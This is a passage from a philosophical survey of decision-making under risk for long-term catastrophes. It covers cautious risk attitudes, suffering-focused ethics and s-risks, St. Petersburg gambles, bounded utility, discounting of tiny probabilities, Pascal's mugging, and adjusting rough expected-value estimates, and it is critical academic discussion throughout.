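Mogensen (2022), in *Respect for others' risk attitudes and the long-run future*, argues that Pettigrew's approach doesn't respect people's attitudes to risk in the way that is supposed to justify it. Suppose a safe option gives Asa and Bea 2 units of wellbeing each, while a gamble gives one of them 5 and the other nothing, depending on a coin flip. Both are cautious and prefer the safe option. But the gamble always produces 5 units in total and the safe option only 4, so someone who cares about the total will choose the gamble however cautious she is. Even if she adopts Asa and Bea's attitude to risk, she will choose the option that neither of them prefers.

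Pettigrew accepts this result in *Utilitarianism and risk* (2023). He thinks we have to give Asa and Bea a justification for our attitude to risk, but not for our choice, because they were thinking about their own wellbeing and we were thinking about the total. This is consistent, but it makes the appeal to respect much weaker, because Asa and Bea could fairly ask what they gain if we adopt their caution and then apply it to total wellbeing rather than their own.

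Kowalczyk and Venkatesh (2024), in *Risk, Non-Identity, and Extinction*, raise a problem about people whose existence depends on the choice. Suppose a woman can have a child in her turbulent twenties or a different child in her settled thirties. The earlier child would have an even chance of a very happy or a very unhappy life and would grow up cautious. The later child would certainly have a satisfactory life but would grow up to love risk. The only person affected is the child she has, and the cautious child would have advised against the gamble, while the risk-loving child would have preferred it. So whichever she chooses, the attitudes she is supposed to respect imply that she should have chosen otherwise.

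A natural repair is to judge each option by the attitudes of the people who would exist if we took it, but this can favour an option that gives them worse prospects. Suppose a couple's child will face the same gamble wherever they live. A child raised in a quiet suburb would have a slightly better life but grow up cautious, while a child raised in the city centre would grow up to love risk. The gamble looks more attractive by the city child's attitude, so the repair implies that the couple should move to the city, even though the child there would have the same chances of slightly worse lives. This is a serious difficulty for any attempt to choose for far-future people by consulting their attitudes, but it doesn't affect someone who is cautious herself.

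Kowalczyk and Venkatesh also think a better explanation of the climbing case is that the leader shouldn't expose people to serious danger without their consent. This would explain why a surgeon may perform a risky but worthwhile operation on a patient who has consented, even if the surgeon doesn't know how cautious the patient is.

Their most practical reply is that even great caution about a long miserable future doesn't justify making extinction more likely. A cautious person can instead work on the likely causes of such a future, such as permanent totalitarianism or war. For any given reduction in the chance of that future, making a decent future more likely is better than making extinction more likely, whatever one's attitude to risk. Trying to bring about extinction could also backfire. People won't all agree to stop having children, so the realistic methods are violent ones like engineered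 pandemics and nuclear war, and a failed attempt might leave the survivors in the kind of future the cautious person fears.

Kowalczyk and Venkatesh argue only that a quick, painless extinction isn't an available option. They leave open whether a cautious person would be wrong to prefer it if she could have it.

They also show that a fear of great risks can conflict with a fear of great suffering. Suppose there is a 30% chance that every civilisation ends in dystopia, worth −100 for each planet, and a 70% chance that every civilisation ends in utopia, worth +100. With r(p) = p², letting one planet take this gamble scores −2, so a cautious person would rather have it empty. If humanity ends itself now, a neighbouring planet still takes the gamble, and the score is −2. If humanity waits before ending itself, it has a 50% chance of developing technology to prevent civilisation there as well.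 Waiting therefore halves the chance of a dystopia there from 30% to 15%, so someone mainly concerned with suffering would wait. But waiting scores −15.5, because it also halves the chance of a utopia, which was already getting less than its full weight.

### Suffering-focused ethics

People who focus on suffering don't need an unusual decision rule. They can maximise expected value and still give terrible outcomes special importance, because they think such outcomes are worse than other people do. Their views come in several forms:

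- On a lexical view, happiness is good, but no amount of it can outweigh any suffering, however slight.
- On a threshold view, ordinary suffering can be outweighed, but beyond some level of severity or quantity no amount of happiness is enough.
- On a weak view, happiness can always outweigh suffering, but at an unequal rate. It might take 100 units of happiness to make up for one unit of suffering.

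There is also an absolute view, on which only suffering counts and happiness has no value at all.

These differences matter for a mixed future like the one with 10^25 unhappy beings and 10^35 happy ones. If the happiness and the suffering are equally intense, a weak view with a rate of 100 to one still ranks this future as enormously good, since the happiness outweighs the suffering by a factor of 10^8. A lexical view ranks it below an empty universe. A threshold view could rank it above or below an empty universe, depending on how badly the unhappy beings suffer. None of these rankings depends on attitudes to risk, because a risk-averse person who was certain of getting this future would value it exactly as a risk-neutral person does.

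In the earlier gamble with a 60% chance of +1, counting the bad future double gives 0.6 × 1 − 0.4 × 2 = −0.2, so survival can rank below extinction on a weak view too. But the exchange rate between happiness and suffering doesn't affect the choice between projects A and B, because both prevent suffering. The rate matters when the alternative to preventing suffering is to create happiness or to keep humanity alive so that others can enjoy it.

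Althaus and Gloor, writing for the Center on Long-Term Risk, apply this to extinction. They compare reducing extinction risk to buying lottery tickets over possible futures. A few tickets lead to something close to utopia, others to much happiness along with serious suffering, and the worst to suffering on an unprecedented scale. Reducing extinction risk is therefore worthwhile only if the expected ratio of happiness to suffering is higher than the minimum ratio one would accept. Some prominent figures in effective altruism, a movement that tries to do as much good as possible with limited resources, privately put the expected ratio at a million to one. Althaus and Gloor think it is probably above one but far below a million. Someone who requires 100 units of happiness for each unit of suffering could therefore reasonably doubt that reducing extinction risk is worthwhile.

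Their alternative is to make terrible outcomes less likely. They argue that this may be easier than creating a utopia, which requires almost everything to go right, whereas there may be many ways to avoid the worst outcomes. They also expect useful work to be left undone because few people are looking for it. The article, last edited in 2019, describes the Center on Long-Term Risk as the only organisation with s-risks as its main focus. The Center for Reducing Suffering now studies them too, so the argument from neglect is a little weaker.

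Althaus and Gloor concede that if the people who control the future care about both happiness and suffering, the happiness they could create would probably exceed the suffering anyone could prevent. Someone who values the two equally might therefore put preventing extinction first. The case for reducing s-risks is strongest for people who already give suffering extra weight, though those who are unsure about ethics also have some reason to spend part of their resources on it.

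### Imposing risks for other people's benefit

Knutsson (2025), in *Ethical analysis of purported risks and disasters*, starts from ordinary judgements about when it is wrong to put someone in danger, and doesn't rely on an exchange rate. Driving fast slightly endangers pedestrians. It may still be justified if it gets an injured stranger to hospital in time to prevent a lifetime of pain, but not if the only purpose is to make somebody's pleasure more intense. Knutsson calls a gain like the added pleasure a pure benefit, because it doesn't relieve anything bad. Exposing people to danger is especially hard to justify when they haven't consented, the possible harm is extreme, and the pure benefit goes to someone else.

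He thinks large-scale efforts to fill space with happy people have all these features. The victims of a terrible future can't consent, and they probably wouldn't have existed in the happy one, so they bear the risk for the benefit of others. Kowalczyk and Venkatesh use the same fact about identity to argue that we can't sensibly defer to future people's attitudes to risk. Knutsson uses it to argue that we can't justify the risk to the victims by saying they also had a chance of happiness.

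Knutsson compares s-risks with extinction and with what he calls personal disasters, such as a serious illness, which ruin one individual's life. If ten billion people die in an extinction, he counts ten billion personal disasters but no further loss from the absence of future generations. He doubts that happiness has positive value, though he tries not to rest the whole analysis on this. Treating someone's chronic pain usually creates little risk for anyone else, which favours helping people now. He also supports work to prevent s-risks, since it doesn't endanger anyone for a pure benefit, and expects the main objection to be that the resources could do more good elsewhere. He prefers measures that serve several aims. For instance, helping the victims of a war of aggression to recover and defend themselves relieves suffering today and may discourage later wars that could lead to an s-risk.

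His argument has awkward consequences for having children. Parents also expose their children to the risk of terrible suffering without the children's consent, yet most people don't think having children is wrong. Knutsson notes that not having a child is an exceptionally effective way of preventing disasters in that child's life. A reader who finds this irrelevant will probably also doubt that lack of consent matters so much for distant generations.

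### The objection that such views welcome the end of the world

If no amount of happiness can outweigh suffering, it seems that anyone who could painlessly destroy the world ought to do it. The lexical view implies this even for a blissful world in which one person will someday prick a finger. A threshold view avoids the pinprick problem, but then some tiny increase in pain must turn suffering that happiness can outweigh into suffering that no amount of happiness can. Weak views have neither problem, but they can also favour extinction if the future looks bleak enough.

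Althaus and Gloor reply that people who want to reduce s-risks should compromise with those who want humanity to flourish in space. They accept that values differ and that other views may be legitimate, and they think both sides will achieve more by cooperating than by fighting. Someone who prioritises reducing suffering should therefore work on what could go wrong in the future and leave others free to ensure that humanity has a future. Moral uncertainty also supports compromise, since even a person who cares mostly about suffering has some reason to keep humanity's options open.

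This is a good reason not to sabotage anyone's work, and people with more conventional values need it too. Two people who agree completely about ethics can disagree about whether the future will be good, and it would be disastrous if the pessimist felt entitled to stop the optimist by force. But the reply doesn't remove the repugnant implication, because the objection is about a case where an attempt to end the world would go perfectly, and the reply only explains why such attempts would go badly in practice.

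Knutsson can answer more directly, because on his view killing people against their will is a disaster for each of them, and he doesn't assume that the right act is always the one that minimises total suffering. A strict lexical consequentialist can't give this answer, so she can only accept the implication and point out that her opponents' view has one too. If enough happiness can outweigh any suffering, it must sometimes be right to let someone be tortured so that enough other people can exist and be happy.

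## The view that very small probabilities may be discounted

Fanaticism, caution and suffering-focused ethics all include project A's one-in-a-billion chance in the calculation. Some philosophers would exclude it, or at least limit how much weight an enormous harm can give it. Their main argument starts from an old puzzle about a coin.

### The St. Petersburg gamble

Russell's gamble W, whose prize starts at 2 happy lives and doubles with each further flip until a fair coin lands heads, is a St. Petersburg gamble. As Barrett (2024), in *In Defence of Moderation*, explains, the expected number of lives is

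1/2 × 2 + 1/4 × 4 + 1/8 × 8 + … = 1 + 1 + 1 + …,

which grows without limit. By expected value, the gamble is better than any fixed number of happy lives, although three times out of four it produces four lives or fewer. It is even better than every result it could possibly have, since each of those is finite. If the coin decides the number of victims instead, someone who maximises expected value would accept a trillion certain victims to avoid a gamble that will probably have two or four.

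A fanatic who gives up expected value still faces the problem. She can build a similar gamble by making each prize so large that the small chance of winning it is, by itself, better than getting the previous prize for certain. Fanaticism guarantees that such prizes exist.

These preferences make her vulnerable to a money pump, a series of trades that each look attractive but together leave her worse off than if she had made none. Suppose she values every dollar equally and holds a free ticket that pays $2 if a coin first lands heads on the first flip, $4 if on the second, $8 if on the third, and so on. She pays a small fee to exchange it for a ticket on a second coin that pays a dollar more at every stage. However the second coin lands, she wins a finite sum, and her old ticket is worth more to her than any finite sum. If she wins $9, for example, because the coin first lands heads on the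 third flip, she will give up the $9 and pay a million dollars to get her old ticket back.

She loses out even if she foresees the trap. Suppose she must choose between two tickets on the same coin, one of which always pays a dollar more. The better ticket comes with a later offer to swap its winnings for a ticket on a new coin, which pays less at every stage than either of the first two. She knows she will accept that offer whatever she wins, so choosing the better ticket means ending up with the worst of the three. She therefore takes the other ticket and gets a dollar less than if she had taken the better one and kept it. She could commit in advance to refusing the swap, but she would then have to turn down an offer that she preferred when it came.

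Fanaticism has unpleasant results even when the possibilities are finite, so its defenders can't fully answer the objection by replying that infinitely many possibilities cause trouble for everyone, as Russell's examples suggest. Kosonen (2022), in *Tiny Probabilities of Vast Value*, imagines Satan offering Pascal a heavily biased coin. If it lands tails, everyone on Earth suffers excruciating pain for fifty years, and then Satan returns with the same offer. Over a billion years of flips, the chance of getting heads even once is one in a googolplex (a 1 followed by 10^100 zeros), but heads would bring a thousand googolplex happy planets. Pascal accepts because the expected value is so high. A researcher who thinks enough happiness can outweigh suffering, and who takes up project A because she multiplies harm by probability, would have to accept the offer too.

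### A limit on how bad things can get

The standard response in decision theory is bounded utility, in which the value used for making decisions approaches an upper or lower limit as the stakes grow. Each additional victim then counts for less than the last in choices under risk, although each can still be just as bad.

Suppose the floor means that no catastrophe can count as worse than 10^12 victims, each counted in full. Project A's one-in-a-billion chance of preventing a catastrophe is then worth at most as much as sparing 1,000 victims, so project B, which spares 10^4, is at least ten times as good. If the floor is a hundred times lower, A is worth up to 10^5 victims and can be better than B, and the idea of a floor doesn't settle where the floor should be.

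Barrett objects that bounded utility can discount large probabilities as well as small ones. Suppose the world almost certainly contains 10^10 happy people, but there is one chance in 10^18 that you are alone in it. One option adds 10^60 happy lives if the other people exist, and the other adds a single happy life if you are alone. If the value of 10^10 lives is close enough to the upper bound on utility, the second option ranks higher. Someone with bounded utility would then give up a nearly certain and immense gain for a negligible chance of a tiny one, which Barrett considers worse than fanaticism.

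Kosonen shows that if the value of an outcome is the sum of everyone's wellbeing, rules with bounded utility also sometimes favour options that are better for nobody and worse for some people. Suppose one option is certain to kill one unknown person out of a million, while another has one chance in 100,000 of killing all of them. Each person is ten times as likely to die under the second option. But a bounded rule still ranks it higher if a million deaths count for less than 100,000 times as much as one death.

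### Ignoring chances below a threshold

Small-probability discounting changes how a person treats probabilities but keeps the same scale of harm. In the simplest version, a person ignores every outcome whose probability falls below some threshold. The idea goes back at least to a 1714 letter by Nicolaus Bernoulli, who introduced the St. Petersburg gamble. Among its recent defenders, Bradley Monton holds that rational people must ignore such outcomes, while Nicholas Smith holds only that they may.

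The proposed thresholds differ enormously. In the eighteenth century, Buffon suggested one in 10,000 and Condorcet one in 144,768. Monton suggests one in two quadrillion, which reduces the value of the St. Petersburg gamble to about 50 lives, since each flip that counts contributes one life. Suppose the whole risk of the catastrophe is one in a billion and project A would remove it. A is then worthless by Buffon's or Condorcet's threshold, and the group should fund B. But A counts in full by Monton's threshold and is still a hundred times better than B, so a group that agrees to ignore negligible probabilities may still have to fund A.

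The main objection to a fixed threshold is that the result depends on how finely we divide outcomes. Someone using Buffon's threshold would take account of a catastrophe with one chance in 5,000. But if we treat a catastrophe on each day of the week as a separate outcome, each of the seven has a probability of about one in 35,000, and she would ignore them all. In a fair lottery with a million tickets, she would have to ignore every possible winner. More elaborate versions ignore only outcomes that are much less likely than the likeliest one, but we can still change their results by dividing the outcomes differently.

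The threshold also looks arbitrary, and it forces a person to reject one of the small steps in the spectrum argument. Barrett answers that "negligible" is a vague word, like "heap". Removing one grain of sand never seems to turn a heap into something else, yet a single grain isn't a heap. Similarly, a slightly smaller chance of a much larger gain seems better at every step because no single step clearly takes the probability from significant to negligible. Most of us accept the early steps and reject the final result, as we would expect if the boundary were vague. This is a good answer to the objection that the threshold is arbitrary, but it leaves a research group without guidance if one in a billion falls in the vague region.

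### Trimming the best and worst outcomes

Tail discounting avoids the problem of dividing outcomes. A person ranks all possible outcomes from worst to best and trims a set probability from each end. In an example from *Against Anti-Fanaticism* (Tarsney 2023), she trims the worst 0.01% and the best 0.01%, then calculates the expected value of the rest. Dividing a catastrophe into seven versions, one for each day of the week, makes no difference because all seven are still at the bad end. She can use the trimmed outcomes to break ties, so she will still accept free protection against a tiny risk.

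If the total risk is one in a billion, she ignores the catastrophe that project A would prevent and chooses B. But tail discounting can also favour the option that makes each of the million people ten times as likely to die, because a one-in-100,000 chance falls within the worst 0.01% of outcomes, which the method ignores.

It also leads to a different money pump. To keep the figures simple, Barrett uses a threshold of 5%, far higher than anyone proposes. Two boxes are both winners with probability 10% or both losers with probability 90%:

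| | Both winners | Both losers |
|---|---|---|
| Safe box | $1,000 | $10 |
| Risky box | an even chance of $1,000,000 or nothing | $20 |

The overall chance of the million is only 5%, so the person ignores it and values the risky box at $20. She values the safe box more, so she pays a small fee for it rather than take the risky one for free. She then learns whether the boxes are winners. If they are losers, the risky box is worth $20 and the safe one $10. If they are winners, the risky box now has a 50% chance of the million, which is far too high to ignore. Either way, she pays again to swap for the risky box, which she could have had for free.

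Discounting small probabilities causes trouble because new information can make a negligible probability significant. Kosonen considers a money pump of this general kind a difficult challenge for anyone who discounts them.

### A small change in a large risk

Tail discounting has a more practical weakness for researchers. It excludes project A when the total risk is tiny, but if the total risk is substantial, even a minute change in it counts in full:

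| Risk before A | Risk after A | Expected victims spared, after trimming the worst 0.01% |
|---|---|---|
| 2 in a billion | 1 in a billion | 0 |
| 10% | 9.9999999% | about 10^6 |

In the second row, trimming removes only 0.01 percentage points of a 10% risk, so nearly all of the risk and the whole of the reduction remain. A is therefore still a hundred times better than B, as it was by expected value. Tarsney likewise points out that if the risk of extinction is 50%, someone who discounts the tails will sacrifice as much for a tiny reduction as someone who discounts nothing.

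Most real choices resemble the second row, in that the outcome already has some appreciable probability and one person can change it very slightly. A candidate usually has some chance of winning without a particular voter's support, and a catastrophe could usually happen or be prevented without a particular safety researcher. Under tail discounting, two researchers who agree on how much a project would reduce a risk can therefore disagree about whether the reduction counts at all, because one thinks the total risk is 1% and the other thinks it is one in a million.

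Bounded utility doesn't reliably prevent this either. If humanity will probably survive and have a wonderful future, utility is probably already close to its upper bound. Saving one more life then adds almost nothing, so a tiny reduction in the remaining risk of extinction can easily count for more.

Barrett prefers to discount differences instead. A person works out what would happen anyway and how much better or worse each option would make it, then ignores the very unlikely extremes of that difference. Project A has one chance in a billion of making any difference, so the person ignores that chance whether the total risk is 10% or two in a billion. This matches the intuition that people shouldn't spend their lives on things that almost certainly won't help, but it is a poor rule for groups. With Buffon's threshold, every crew in the asteroid example that expected the others to launch would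 ignore its own one-in-15,000 chance of making a difference and not launch.

A person who ignores small differences in probability can also end up trading in a circle. Suppose the threshold is again 5% and she is certain to receive $1,000,000. She accepts a sure $50 in exchange for lowering that chance by 5 percentage points, a loss she ignores. After making the same trade again, she has a sure $100 and a 90% chance of the million. The 10-point difference from her original chance is too large to ignore, so she trades back for the certain million. If each trade carries a fee, she has paid three fees to return to where she began.

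### Why no rule can always prefer the sure improvement

Tarsney proves that this kind of problem is very general. Suppose someone always prefers saving one more life for certain to changing the probability of any outcome by one in 1,000, however much is at stake. She has an option that will save 1,001 people whichever of 1,000 numbered balls is drawn from an urn. She can swap it for one that saves only one person if ball 1 is drawn and 1,002 people otherwise. By her rule, the swap is an improvement.

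The next option saves 1,003 people, but only two if ball 1 or ball 2 is drawn. Each further swap adds one life to every outcome, then subtracts 1,001 lives from the outcome for one more ball. After 1,000 swaps, the subtraction has been made for every ball, and the final option saves exactly 1,000 people for certain. She preferred each option to the one before it, but she ends up saving 1,000 people instead of the original 1,001.

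The proof works for any threshold and needs only three assumptions: that any outcome could be better, that a better outcome for certain is preferable to a worse one for certain, and that preferences shouldn't be circular. With a threshold of one in 10^15, the circle would have about 10^15 steps, so nobody could exploit it in practice. Tarsney still thinks circular preferences are a serious drawback, and it is hard to disagree when the person's preferences lead her to let someone die for no benefit.

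### Barrett's defence of moderation

Barrett accepts that discounting has strange consequences, but thinks fanaticism does no better on any of these points and is much less plausible to begin with. People who discount are vulnerable to money pumps, but so are fanatics, whose losses can be unlimited. People who discount by trimming the tails of a distribution must let events in ancient Egypt affect their choices, but Russell showed that fanatics must too, unless they give up stochastic dominance. Discounting differences between options makes such events irrelevant, though Barrett concedes that it also sometimes violates stochastic dominance.

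Barrett also points out that fanatics can't confine themselves to finite stakes. If any chance of an infinitely good outcome is better than any finite gain, a consistent fanatic should devote herself to finding actions that make such an outcome even slightly more likely, since nobody can be completely certain that no such actions exist. He concludes that we can rule out fanaticism, and that the remaining question is which moderate view to hold.

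Whether to discount very small probabilities depends largely on whether we should care about the difference we make or about how things turn out. Barrett is attracted to the first view, and Tarsney insists on the second. A researcher who wants her own work to matter has reason to discount very small probabilities of making a difference. If she mainly wants the catastrophe not to happen, it is hard to see why a reduction in the risk should count for less because it is a small part of the total.

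### Tarsney's middle position

By 2026 Tarsney had concluded that a range of attitudes between two extremes can be rational. In his view, full fanaticism is irrational because of the St. Petersburg gamble, and always preferring the sure improvement is irrational because it leads to circular preferences. He allows a person between these extremes to use bounded utility and set the upper and lower limits wherever she likes, as long as better outcomes always count for more.

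She may also have no settled preference between a sure thing and a long shot, provided she respects her earlier choices. In the urn example, she could accept the first 999 swaps but would then have to refuse the last, which would leave her with a result certainly worse than her starting point. She can therefore behave much like someone who ignores tiny probabilities, until she has to stop to stay consistent.

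On this view, a research group can rationally fund either A or B. The view also implies that someone could reasonably risk a wonderful future for one chance in 10^100 of an even better one. Tarsney acknowledges the worry that this gives too little guidance, but he thinks we have less freedom in real choices than these examples suggest, because we are so uncertain about the rest of the world.

### How background uncertainty restores expected value

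Tarsney (2018), in *Exceeding Expectations*, argues that even people who reject expected value must often choose as if they accepted it. His argument relies on stochastic dominance and on background uncertainty, meaning uncertainty about good and bad things that our choice doesn't affect. An example of Barrett's shows how the two combine. One option saves one life for certain, and the other has a 20% chance of saving 1,000. Somewhere else, between zero and four people will survive whatever we do:

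| Chance | 20% | 20% | 20% | 20% | 20% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Survivors elsewhere | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
| Total with the sure option | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
| Total with the gamble | 1,000 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |

Considered alone, the gamble doesn't dominate the sure option, because it will probably save nobody. But the possible totals are 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5 with the sure option and 1, 2, 3, 4 and 1,000 with the gamble, all equally likely. Anyone who cares about the total and respects stochastic dominance must therefore choose the gamble, however cautious she is. In this table, the result depends on the gamble succeeding when there are fewest survivors elsewhere, but the Indus Valley example showed that a wide enough spread of background uncertainty has the same effect even when the two are unrelated.

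Tarsney's rough condition is that a small chance of a vastly larger gain dominates a sure gain if the background uncertainty has fat enough tails and the chance exceeds the sure gain divided by the spread of that uncertainty (its interquartile range). Project B spares 10^4 victims and A has a one-in-a-billion chance of sparing vastly more, so A dominates if the spread is greater than about 10^4 ÷ 10^-9 = 10^13 victims. Tarsney estimates that uncertainty about past human lives alone amounts to billions of lives. If one victim counts for about as much as one life, that is at least a thousand times too small. Counting animals could make up the difference, since estimates of how many vertebrates are alive today vary by several powers of ten.

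He applies the same condition to a $3,500 donation, which could save about one life through a public health charity. The estimates he uses imply that spending the money on reducing extinction risk instead would lower that risk by between one in seven trillion and one in three billion. After he allows for the chance that survival wouldn't lead to a vast future, some of these figures meet the level needed for dominance and others fall short. He thinks a careful analysis would probably favour reducing extinction risk, though that judgement depends on probabilities nobody can measure.

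When the probability is below that level, stochastic dominance no longer requires taking the long shot, however large the stakes. Tarsney's example is the remote possibility that you are carrying an unknown pathogen that could wipe out humanity. If estimates of the value of the future are large enough, maximizing expected value might require you to avoid restaurants for life and wear full protective equipment to work. These precautions reduce the risk so little compared with the sacrifice that a person who has bounded utility, or who ignores the most extreme, improbable outcomes, can refuse to take them.

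The argument also does not work against someone who discounts differences, as Barrett is inclined to, because she has already given up stochastic dominance for total outcomes. It does not apply to someone who thinks lives elsewhere do not affect how good her options are, either.

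## The view that the estimates are too unreliable to steer by

A research group could accept expected value, refuse to ignore even tiny probabilities, and still decline to fund project A. A's advantage over B comes from two numbers, a probability of one in a billion and 10^15 victims, and nobody has measured either. People who take this position doubt that anyone has estimates reliable enough to use in the calculation.

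### Pascal's mugging

In *Pascal's Mugging* (2007), Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of MIRI, imagined a stranger who demands five dollars and threatens to use magic powers to simulate and kill 3^^^^3 people if he doesn't get it. The arrows stand for repeated exponentiation. 3^^3 is about 7.6 trillion, 3^^^3 is a tower of threes 7.6 trillion levels high, and 3^^^^3 is far larger still. The stranger is almost certainly lying, but even if the probability that he is telling the truth had millions of zeros after the decimal point, the expected death toll would still be too large to imagine.

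Yudkowsky was concerned with how we assign probabilities. A common formal version of Occam's razor halves the probability of a hypothesis for every extra bit of information needed to describe it. But a very short description can specify a gigantic number, so the threatened harm can grow much faster than the probability shrinks.

Bostrom (2009), in *Pascal's mugging*, tells the story with smaller numbers. A mugger who has forgotten his gun asks Pascal for ten livres, which are worth one happy day to Pascal, and promises to use magic tomorrow to give him 10^18 extra happy days. Pascal has already put the chance that the mugger will keep any such promise at one in 10^16. The expected gain is therefore 10^-16 × 10^18 = 100 happy days, compared with the one he would give up, so Pascal hands over his wallet.

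Pascal's mistake may be that he named his probability before he heard the offer. Earlier in the story, he lowers his estimate as the promise grows, giving the mugger perhaps one chance in 1,000 of repaying 100 livres but a much lower chance of repaying 20,000. Baumann (2009), a philosopher at Swarthmore College and not the Baumann who classified s-risks, notes in *Counting on numbers* that the mugger never objects to this reasoning. Pascal could also apply it to the offer of happy days. But it protects him only if his confidence falls fast enough. If a tenfold larger promise is a tenth as credible, the expected value stays the same. If each tenfold increase only halves his confidence, the expected value rises fivefold each time, and the mugger can raise it as high as he likes by promising more.

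The economist Robin Hanson suggested why confidence should fall that fast, and Yudkowsky sets out his argument in a later post, *Pascal's Muggle*. Among N people, only a handful can be in a position to decide the fate of all N. Before seeing any evidence, a person should therefore put the probability of being one of them at no more than a small multiple of 1/N. This "leverage penalty" cancels whatever number the mugger names, so the decision depends only on the evidence he can produce.

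Yudkowsky objects that for large enough numbers, no evidence would ever suffice. In his story, the mugger offers to save a googolplex of lives, then tears open the sky to show that he has the power to do it. Someone who started with a probability of one in a googolplex still has to refuse, because a malfunction in her own brain will always be more likely. She also has to reject a simple, well-confirmed theory of physics if it implies that humanity could have a googolplex of descendants. Even so, Yudkowsky knows of no better starting point than combining this penalty with the one for complexity.

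At more realistic scales the penalty is quite easy to overcome. Yudkowsky supposes that the future could contain 10^80 centuries of life, which gives a starting probability of about 10^-68 that people on Earth are in a position to determine it. That is roughly the probability of one particular sequence of 226 coin flips, and anyone can produce a sequence that improbable by flipping a coin for half an hour. For a position to affect 10^15 victims, the penalty is equivalent to about 50 flips. The penalty is enough to dismiss the mugger's claim, but the group still has to look at the evidence to judge project A. *What is so wrong with the dogmatic solution to recklessness*, which favours plain confidence that muggers are lying or mistaken, also concedes that some long shots would be worth taking despite scepticism about large effects.

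### Muggings and honest long shots

In the undated manuscript *Waging War on Pascal's Mugger*, Kaczmarek argues that the mugger's offer differs in kind from an ordinary long shot. He compares two requests for his pocket change. A shifty man promises to save a quadrillion people in another dimension with a magic spell. A warlord who is withholding medicine from millions of children promises to release it if it snows in Los Angeles at dawn in seven days. Even if the two offers have the same expected value, most people would walk away from the first and accept the second.

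Kaczmarek's explanation is that snow in Los Angeles fits our understanding of how the world works, while magic would force us to abandon that understanding. His first proposed rule lets people ignore any outcome that would require a large enough change to their picture of the world. The rule fails when they are unsure which picture is right. If someone is evenly torn between two theories of physics, and a device in their garage would destroy the world under one of them, they shouldn't switch it on just because the other theory makes that outcome outlandish. He therefore counts an outcome as outlandish only if the person has very little confidence, in total, in the theories under which it could happen.

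By this test, a person can't dismiss an AI that tortures digital minds as outlandish merely because they doubt such minds can suffer if they put the chance that they can at 20%, but they can if they put it at one in a trillion. The test helps separate magic from engineering, but it brings back the problem of where to set a threshold, this time for theories instead of outcomes.

It also fails to stop some muggings. In *Pascal's Mugger Strikes Again*, Balfour has a stranger in a pub ask for a pint, appealing only to plausible facts about the long-term future and realistic, though infinitesimal, chances that everyday actions affect it. The stranger claims no magic powers that we could dismiss as far-fetched. The natural reply is that refusing the pint could help the future just as easily, but whether that is so depends on the pint's effects, which a general rule about far-fetched stories can't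 establish.

### Adjusting for the roughness of an estimate

Bostrom's Pascal never considers that his calculation could be wrong. Russell's *Planning for Pascal's Mugging* (2022) continues the story with a friend who advises Pascal to allow for mistakes about his true expected utilities. Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, had already proposed a way to do this in GiveWell's *Why we can't take expected value estimates literally (even when they're unbiased)* (2011).

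His everyday example is a choice between a restaurant with three reviews averaging 5 stars and one with 200 reviews averaging 4.75. Most of us would trust the second rating more. A beer-rating website accounts for the number of reviews by giving every beer ten imaginary reviews at the site's average of 3.66. With the same formula, the first restaurant scores (3 × 5 + 10 × 3.66) ÷ 13, or about 3.97, and the second about 4.70.

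The imaginary reviews act as a prior, meaning what we would believe before seeing the particular evidence. For charities, Karnofsky uses a normal distribution, the familiar bell curve, centred on zero with a spread (standard deviation) of s. Zero stands for an average result. If an estimate E has a normally distributed error with a spread of e, then

adjusted value = E × s² ÷ (s² + e²).

A precise estimate survives almost intact, while a rough one shrinks towards zero. For a back-of-the-envelope estimate, Karnofsky assumes that the error is as large as the estimate itself, so that the true value could easily be zero or 2E. The formula becomes

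adjusted value = E × s² ÷ (s² + E²).

This rises until E equals s, where the adjusted value is half of s, and then it falls. Past that point, a higher estimate is a reason to expect *less*. A follow-up post, GiveWell's *Maximizing cost-effectiveness via critical inquiry*, shows how independent estimates help when they agree. With s set to 1, the figures are:

| Estimate | Adjusted value from one rough estimate | Adjusted value from 100 independent ones |
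|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5 | 0.99 |
| 10 | 0.1 | 5 |
| 100 | 0.01 | 0.99 |
| 1,000 | 0.001 | 0.1 |

A mugger who threatens a hundred people is therefore less worrying than one who threatens a single person, and a threat to 3^^^^3 people carries almost no weight. A research group could raise the adjusted value of project A by finding separate lines of evidence for it. But Karnofsky warns that different estimates usually share data and assumptions, and people who study s-risks work from the same few scenarios.

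### Whether the result depends on the bell curve

In a comment on the follow-up post, the researcher Carl Shulman objected that a normal distribution makes outstanding successes practically impossible. It gives a charity about one chance in hundreds of billions of being more than seven standard deviations better than the median. Yet smallpox vaccination and the Green Revolution did far more good than typical projects, and someone who held this prior would have to deny that even in hindsight. Shulman also argued that the prior leads to the absurd prediction that humanity is doomed to a short or cramped future, because tracking dangerous asteroids was immensely valuable if humanity could have a vast future, and the prior implies that no project is immensely valuable.

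The philosopher Toby Ord agreed that the bell curve's upper tail is too thin. He also doubted that the error should grow as fast as the estimate. If the error grew only with the square root of the estimate, the adjusted value would rise towards a limit and never fall. Karnofsky accepted that nobody should literally use a normal prior for lives saved, but replied that his conclusion broadly holds for other distributions, including heavy-tailed ones, in which extreme successes are rare but not practically impossible.

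He is right if we keep his assumption about errors. As long as the prior has a finite average, a heavy tail only delays or slows the fall, because an estimate of a million could still easily have come from a project worth nothing. The fall disappears if we also assume that errors are multiplicative, meaning that an estimate is typically too high or too low by some factor. The adjusted value is then a fixed fraction of any very high estimate, and a higher estimate always gives a higher adjusted value.

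The fraction can still be small enough to change which project comes out ahead. If an estimate is typically off by a factor of ten, and projects at least ten times as effective are 32 times as rare, the adjustment divides a very high estimate by about 200. Project A's estimate then falls from 10^6 expected victims spared to 5,000, half as many as B spares. But if such projects are only 16 times as rare, the adjustment divides by about 41, and A comes out ahead again, sparing roughly 24,000. Nobody knows whether 16 or 32 is closer to the truth for research on s-risks.

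The choice between the two assumptions about errors depends on whether a high estimate is evidence of high value. A mugger's number is no evidence because he can name any number he likes, while a careful calculation is some evidence, even if it is very rough. Project A falls between these cases. Its estimate multiplies several guesses that could each be off by some factor, but it may also rest on a mistake that would make the project worthless.

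### The optimizer's curse

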